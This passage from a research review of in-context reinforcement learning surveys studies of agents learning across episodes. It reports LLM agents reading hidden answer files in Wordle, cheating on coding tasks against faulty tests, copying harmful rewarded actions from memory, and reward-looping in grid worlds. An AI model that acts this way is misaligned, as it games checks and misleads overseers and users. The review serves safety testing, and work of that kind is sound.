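The late start is weaker evidence of learning than it seems. If a model without memory looked for the file at random in one game out of five, its first exploit would still come after the third game about half the time. But it would read the file in only one out of five later games, so the near-certain repetition does suggest that memory matters.

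The models may have remembered something very simple. Once an agent has found the answer, it only has to return to the same place, much like the rule Marks proposed for Dark Room. In one run, Gemini's reasoning included a reference to a file it had used in the previous game and a discussion of whether the same approach would work again. The agent does not need the score to learn this, because a file containing the answer is obviously useful.

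Two other models, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, never read the file in this experiment. In a separate test, both always read it when their instructions gave its location, but never in five versions where they had to find it themselves. This suggests that they were willing to use the exploit but didn't explore enough to find it. If so, their good behaviour may not last once models get better at exploring.

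The basic Wordle instructions did not forbid reading other files, and Roth and colleagues accept that an agent may open one out of curiosity. They consider repeated use more likely to be deliberate. In a related experiment with single games, explicitly banning hacks and unintended behaviour reduced exploits but did not eliminate them.

### Separating memory from extra attempts

Roth's Wordle experiment did not test the agent with its memory cleared between games. Shao and colleagues tested models both with and without a record of past actions and feedback. They wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with such a record followed by a new request. When given the record, leading models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made harmful choices in more than 60 per cent of cases, picking an action that had scored well before but now harmed the user or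 the company. In one medical case, Gemini told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. Without the record, the models never chose such actions.

The record clearly caused the behaviour. But in these cases the researchers wrote the experiences by hand, so the agents did not discover anything by trial and error. The agents may also have copied the actions in the record without using the feedback. This is a serious possibility given how little the rewards mattered in Kwon's experiments, and reversing the feedback would test it.

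Zhong and colleagues compared how often models cheated with one submission and with repeated submissions. They changed the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written description, so a program could pass only by violating the description. They instructed the models to follow the description and to stop if they found a faulty test. On average, models cheated in 33 per cent of tasks with one submission and 38 per cent when they could submit again after feedback. On the original, solvable tasks, allowing resubmission raised the success rate from 80 to 83 per cent.

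This effect is much smaller than McKee-Reid's, perhaps because these models often cheated on the first submission. Some of the increase may come simply from having more chances.

When Zhong and colleagues let the models flag a task for a human and leave the loop, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Much of the OpenAI models' cheating evidently depended on a loop that kept rejecting their work and gave them no acceptable way to leave. McKee-Reid's models were in a similar position.

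### Learning from wrong test results

Feedback can also mislead an agent that has no way to tamper with anything. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made two tests wrong in each of 184 programming problems by swapping their expected outputs. The model wrote a program, received one failed test as feedback, and could revise its program, for eight rounds in total. Hidden tests, all correct, measured whether the program worked.

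| Model | Correct on the first attempt | Correct after eight revisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4% | 78.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B with COBALT training | 47.0% | 41.4% |
| The same, with wrong feedback added to training | 47.7% | 50.5% |

GPT-5 fell to 71.4 per cent after the first round, then went up and down as it undid and repeated its mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse, although it improved steadily on a similar set of problems with correct tests. The contrast is good evidence that the content of the feedback, and not only the extra attempts, changed the programs. However, a failed test gives the supposedly correct output for a particular input, which is much more informative than a score. Following it is closer to accepting a correction than to learning by trial and error.

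"Reward hacking" may also be a misleading name for some of this behaviour. In most models, the most common error was to reinterpret the problem so that the wrong test made sense, and only a minority of errors involved hard-coding the wrong answer as a special case. An agent that reinterprets the problem may be relying too heavily on the test. Its program still passes a visible test without solving the actual problem, and the error is harder to spot than a special case.

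COBALT trains a model to write the next program in a recorded series of attempts. Together with earlier fine-tuning, ordinary COBALT training increased the number of revisions that changed a program to satisfy a wrong test from 229 to 855 for Qwen3 8B, and from 61 to 196 for another small model, R1-Distill 8B. Greater skill may explain part of this increase, because the count includes only programs that also pass all the correct visible tests. Before training, Qwen3 8B lost about 10 per cent of its initial accuracy over the eight rounds. After training, it lost about 12 per cent, so the loss grew much less than the number of these revisions.

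Chen and colleagues then added wrong feedback to the training records. The counts fell from 855 to 85 for Qwen3 8B and from 196 to 119 for R1-Distill 8B. On a separate coding benchmark with correct tests, the added data lowered Qwen3 8B's score by about half a percentage point and raised R1-Distill's by about one. The researchers think this training may make a model more reluctant to accept feedback on difficult problems. They made the training and test errors in the same way, by swapping outputs, so the models may have learned to resist only this type of error.

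### Learned or recalled

When a model finds an exploit after several games and then repeats it, the idea probably comes from training, even though the behavior looks like learning from reward. Internet text has many examples of people looking up the answers or telling a boss that unfinished work is done, so a model may already know these tricks even if it doesn't use them on its first attempt.

In that case, the model would mainly use the low scores to identify what kind of task it faces. If an honest report keeps failing, the model can infer that the task rewards a dishonest one and switch to a strategy it already knows. This task inference fits McKee-Reid's results at least as well as a general learning algorithm does. In the Wordle runs, the model must at least have learned the file's location, because the researchers had put the file there.

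Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tried to limit recall by not explaining the goals or rewards of their tasks. They adapted a set of small grid worlds from 2017 and gave models only the grid, their own position and the available actions. In one grid, the agent is supposed to go round a track. In one run, GPT-5-mini began moving back and forth between two squares after 36 of its 50 steps, repeatedly collecting the same reward. It noted the repetition in its written reasoning but carried on.

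The model could read only the last four steps, so simply repeating whatever had just been rewarded could produce this behaviour. Recall is less likely without the explanations but still possible, because the grid worlds are well known and a model might recognise one from its layout.

A stricter experiment would offer several unfamiliar shortcuts, only one of which raises the score, and change which one works from run to run. A model that learns from reward would come to use the shortcut that raises the score, while a model that relies on recall would favour the one that looks most familiar. The experiment should also give false scores in some runs and no scores in others. None of these studies combined such controls, so they show that accumulated experience can lead models to exploit their scoring, but not how much of the effect comes from reward.

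### What tests of first attempts can miss

For safety testing, when the exploit appears matters more than where it comes from. A test made up of single attempts would have found no exploits by GPT-4o mini on McKee-Reid's checklist task, even with 10,000 attempts.

Roth and colleagues also ranked models on a larger set of games, with only three games per run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read a hidden answer in one of its 55 runs (1.8 per cent). Those runs covered 11 different games, so the result is not directly comparable with the ten-game Wordle runs. But if models often need several games to find an exploit, three-game runs will tend to underestimate how often they use one in longer work.

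The length of the test should therefore match how long the agent will keep using its memory. For an agent that saves notes or searchable logs, this can be much longer than one session. Testers can then repeat the same series with the memory wiped between attempts and compare the exploit rates to measure how much the accumulated experience contributes to exploitation.

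## Safety limits and changing conditions in agents that keep adapting

An agent that keeps learning after release will still make mistakes. These are harmless in a simulated room, but a robot that has to learn which objects are fragile may break some of them in the process. The task can also change while the agent is working on it, leaving the agent with outdated experience in its context.

### Exploring within a cost budget

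*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* presents the first method for limiting harm while an agent adapts in context. The method, SCARED, uses a cost signal alongside the reward, such as a cost of 1 for each step onto a hidden obstacle. The user sets a cost budget per episode. The context records the cost of every step, and the network also receives the budget remaining in the current episode. With a budget of 5, the remaining budget drops to 4 after the first collision.

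Training maximises reward over a whole series of episodes, as in RL², but under a constraint:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} G_k\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C_k] \le \delta \ \text{ for every episode } k$$

Here $G_k$ is the total reward in episode $k$, $C_k$ is its total cost and $\delta$ is the budget. The limit applies even to the first episode, when the agent knows least. To enforce it, the training program subtracts a penalty from the reward:

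$$\lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(0,\ \mathbb{E}[C_k] - \delta)$$

The weight $\lambda$ grows as long as the worst episode is over budget. If the budget is 5 and two episodes have average costs of 3 and 9, the penalty is $4\lambda$. The 2 units left over in the first episode do not offset the excess in the second.

The researchers proved that any point where these updates settle solves the constrained problem, but they did not prove that training reaches such a point. The constraint also limits only the average cost, so a single run can still exceed the budget.

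They tested the method in an 81-square Dark Room with 25 hidden obstacles, where reaching the goal ends the episode. Two similar environments use a simulated point robot and a car without the sensors that would normally detect obstacles. In two others, a half-cheetah and an ant must run at target speeds left out of training.

### Results outside the training range

A test that only moves hidden goals to new squares can be easy, because the agent may interpolate between goals from training. In the obstacle environments, the researchers therefore placed goals and obstacles mostly near the centre during training and mostly near the edge during testing. The probability of choosing a square at distance $d$ from the centre was proportional to $e^{-0.5d}$ in training and $e^{0.5d}$ in testing.

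By this formula, about 18 per cent of training goals and 62 per cent of test goals lie along the walls of the Dark Room. Goals at the edge were therefore less common in training but not new. (The paper's proof that the two distributions separate uses squared distance, which would make them far rarer.)

With its weights frozen, SCARED earned more reward and incurred less cost over successive episodes in all five environments. Larger cost budgets led to bolder behaviour and more reward, and nearly all episodes stayed within budget.

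Algorithm distillation did worse. The researchers trained a transformer on the histories of a conventional safe learner, and gave it the costs and a target for the remaining cost. In the Dark Room, it improved more slowly than SCARED. With the point robot and the car, its reward rose but its cost did not fall. With the ant, its cost rose and its reward fell. Two methods that update their weights during testing also failed to learn safe behaviour.

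Noise distillation, which uses artificial histories, failed to generalise in the Dark Room with obstacles. The researchers attribute this to the noise, which produces random variation instead of structured exploration, so the histories contain little meaningful obstacle avoidance. A demonstrator that already knows a safe route may hit an obstacle by chance, but it then carries on with the same route, so the histories never show a collision changing later behaviour. However, noise distillation had worked for unseen goals in the ordinary Dark Room. This test both added obstacles and moved the goals outwards, so either change could have caused the failure.

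SCARED reduces harm but cannot eliminate it, because the agent learns where an obstacle is by hitting it. That may be acceptable if the result is a scratched robot, but not if it is an accident that must never happen. The method also needs a sensible budget and a signal for every relevant kind of harm. The researchers say it does not remove the risk from hazards missing from the cost signal, and they recommend using it alongside human oversight and other safeguards.

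### When the better arm changes

In the SCARED tests, each task stayed the same throughout a run. If the obstacles had moved, the agent's record of past collisions would have been out of date. The remaining budget would still have been correct, because a program updates it from actual costs.

A two-armed bandit shows how much old evidence can matter. The left arm wins with probability 0.9 and the right arm with probability 0.1, and these probabilities swap after 50 pulls. Suppose an agent has pulled the left arm all 50 times and won 45. The counting program described earlier then estimates the probability of winning as 0.88 for the left arm and 0.5 for the untried right arm.

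After the swap, the left arm usually loses. Its surplus of 40 wins shrinks by 0.8 per pull on average, so the program needs about 50 more pulls before the right arm looks as good. An inference program that assumes the better arm never changes takes as long, because it starts with odds of $9^{40}$ to 1 in favour of the left arm and each loss only divides them by 9.

| Program | Typical pulls on the left arm after the swap |
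|---|---|
| Counting every pull | About 50 |
| Inference, assuming the task is fixed | About 50 |
| Counting only the last 10 pulls | 5 or 6 |
| Inference, allowing a 2% chance of a swap at each pull | 2 or 3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 or 2 |

A single early failure can make the delay much longer. If the counting program had tried the right arm once at the start and lost, it would estimate 0.33 for that arm and need about 120 pulls to return to it.

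The simplest program recovers fastest, so quick recovery is not evidence of a sophisticated learning algorithm. Forgetting quickly also causes mistakes. If the arms had win probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, ten pulls of the better arm would include fewer than five wins about a quarter of the time, and the program with the short memory would repeatedly leave that arm even though it was still the better one.

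Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, survey this problem and define the value of a piece of context by its effect on decisions:

$$\nu_t(c) = \mathbb{E}\left[Q_t(s,a \mid C) - Q_t(s,a \mid C \setminus \{c\})\right]$$

This is the agent's expected future reward with item $c$ in its context minus its expected future reward without it. After the swap, the old wins on the left arm have negative value for the counting program. They become useful again if the arms swap back, so deleting everything old is not a general solution. Run and Ding warn that written notes are especially risky for language-model agents, because a rule that is no longer true still reads as confident advice.

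### Why stable training does not teach change detection

To detect a change, an agent needs to know roughly when each reward arrived and what earlier results would have predicted. It also has to judge whether a run of bad results more likely reflects bad luck or a change in the task, which depends on how often tasks change. In the bandit, two pulls of a good arm have only a 1% chance of both losing by luck, so two losses in a row are strong evidence of a swap if one is at all likely.

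Training on stable tasks does not reward a network for detecting changes or discounting old evidence. In a stable bandit, a win from 50 pulls ago is as informative as one from the last pull, so a network that discounts the older win makes worse predictions. Run and Ding note that learning histories from stable tasks provide clean examples of improvement but may not teach change detection. They suggest checking whether the training data includes contexts in which useful evidence becomes invalid, and whether training then rewards the model for changing its behaviour. Testing on held-out tasks is not enough, because a model can handle every new task well and still fail when one changes halfway through.

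Some designs prevent an agent from detecting change. Lee's decision-pretrained transformers usually read shuffled records without position information. Such a model receives the same input whether 45 wins came before ten losses or after them.

Transformers can represent the necessary computation. In *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025) constructed weights that approximate an existing method with two parts. One part runs a learning algorithm on stretches of recent data of different lengths. The other restarts the learning when a test detects a significant change. With enough training data and a large enough network, the reward lost by not always choosing the currently best action grows, up to logarithmic factors, no faster than

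$$\sqrt{JT}$$

where $T$ is the number of pulls and $J$ is the number of stable stretches. LinUCB, which never forgets, can go on losing a fixed amount per pull. But the guarantee is for a transformer that imitates an algorithm already able to handle changes. It also requires a number of training records proportional to $T^3 \log T$, or about 7 billion times an unstated constant for 1,000 pulls.

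The experiments used 100,000 records per setting. In the harder test, a cosine wave multiplied all the rewards, so the best arm regularly became the worst. The waves repeated every 50 to 200 pulls in training, and about every 56 and 40 pulls in the test. The transformer did about as well as the specialised algorithms and sometimes better. This is evidence that training on changing tasks works, even when the test tasks change somewhat faster than the training tasks. It is weaker evidence that the transformer can detect changes in general, because it could have learned to infer the length of the wave and predict the next reversal.

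The Frozen Lake model trained by Rentschler and Roberts also recovered almost fully when the map changed without warning. But the change came after 30 episodes, and the maps in training had changed every 20 to 40 episodes, so even the timing was within the training range.

### Whether the learner has its own objective

Some safety researchers worry about what objective a learning algorithm would optimise for if a network learned one. A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that itself searches for actions that score well on some objective, which may differ from the one its training rewarded. A common analogy is evolution, which selected people for reproductive success but produced people who want many other things.

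In 2020, discussion of this worry turned to the early work on recurrent networks. Adam Scholl's post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* summarised an interview with Botvinick, DeepMind's director of neuroscience research and a co-author of that work. Botvinick described a second learning algorithm emerging "out of thin air" while his group trained a network with reinforcement learning. By this account, it is enough that a system has memory and that a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains its weights on a sequence of similar tasks. Botvinick's group also proposed that the brain's dopamine system trains the prefrontal cortex in much the same way. One reader called the result evidence that mesa-optimisation is likely and hard to avoid.

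Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, objected in the discussion of Scholl's post that the result was unsurprising, since the best policy in a bandit problem has to use past rewards. Shah accepted that the network had learned a learning algorithm, but saw "~zero evidence" that its weights encoded a search. Behaviour alone cannot show whether a network is searching or has memorised what good behaviour looks like. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the 2019 paper that introduced the term mesa-optimisation, agreed that the result was not new evidence of mesa-optimisation.

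Another commenter suggested that the network might follow a simple rule, such as usually choosing the option that had given the most reward in the last ten steps. A reply cited research suggesting that such networks instead track the quantities a Bayes-optimal agent needs, and Mikulik's group later found this in bandits. But a network can track these quantities without having an objective that differs from the reward.

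Scholl's best counterargument was about the brain and did not depend on the bandits. If the brain, the only known general learner, contains one learning algorithm trained by another, capable artificial systems may end up with the same structure. That is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but the argument relies on a disputed theory of the brain and gives little indication of what the inner algorithm would optimize for.

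Shah's argument seems right about the evidence, but it does not reduce the risk, because an expected result can still be dangerous. Shah even thought that any intelligent system trained by deep reinforcement learning would have to learn without weight updates. It is still unclear whether such a learner follows the rewards it receives or something that coincided with reward in training. For example, the Adaptive Agent repeatedly took the unrewarded left-hand path, which fits either a preference for black cubes or a habit of going left. To tell these apart, researchers would have to put the cube and the reward in different places, with neither on the left.

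### What tests before release can cover

An agent that follows a narrow rule or recalls stored behaviour should fail in similar ways whenever it faces tasks outside the family it was trained on. For instance, an agent that always returns to the last rewarded square will walk to the wrong place after the goal moves. Testers can look for these failures by changing one feature of the task at a time. Their findings should still apply after release, because new experience changes such an agent's behaviour only in limited ways.

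Task inference can produce failures that are harder to recognise. The agent treats an unfamiliar task as the familiar one that fits best, so it may work skilfully towards the wrong goal. If the family of training tasks is small, testers can check what the agent does when given evidence for each task, and when given evidence that fits none of them. In a family as large as XLand's, they can test only a sample of the tasks.

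With a learned algorithm, the agent's behaviour depends on the rewards it receives in use. The customer-service agent in Shao's example might learn to solve problems or to hand out unwanted refunds, depending on what earns good ratings. Testers therefore need to vary the rewards as well as the tasks, including rewards that favour bad behaviour.

Researchers cannot test an agent on every possible history. Fifty pulls of a two-armed bandit with wins and losses can produce $4^{50}$ histories, or about $10^{30}$. But a program that chooses by counting the wins and losses on each arm uses only four tallies, and 50 pulls can produce only 23,426 combinations of these. If researchers could establish that a network runs such an algorithm, they could test it much more thoroughly. Nobody has done this for agents as complex as the ones now in use.

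A commenter in the same discussion drew a similar distinction between "locating" a known task and learning a new one. If a safety case depends on an agent lacking an ability, an agent that can learn may acquire it after release. The commenter added that limiting an agent to locating known tasks might not help much, because developers can misjudge how far its existing skills extend.

To test how an agent handles change, Run and Ding recommend comparing its behaviour in the same situation with different contexts:

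- no past experience
- valid evidence about the current task
- the same valid evidence plus successful episodes from before the change
- a history that starts exactly at the change

If an agent scores lower on a changed task when its context includes successful episodes from the original task, those episodes are misleading it. The episodes should provide strong evidence, since weak evidence is easy to ignore. Returning to the original task later shows whether the agent has forgotten too much.

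The same design would suit agents like SCARED. Testers could move the obstacles halfway through a run, then compare the cost of later episodes when the old collisions stay in the context and when they are removed.
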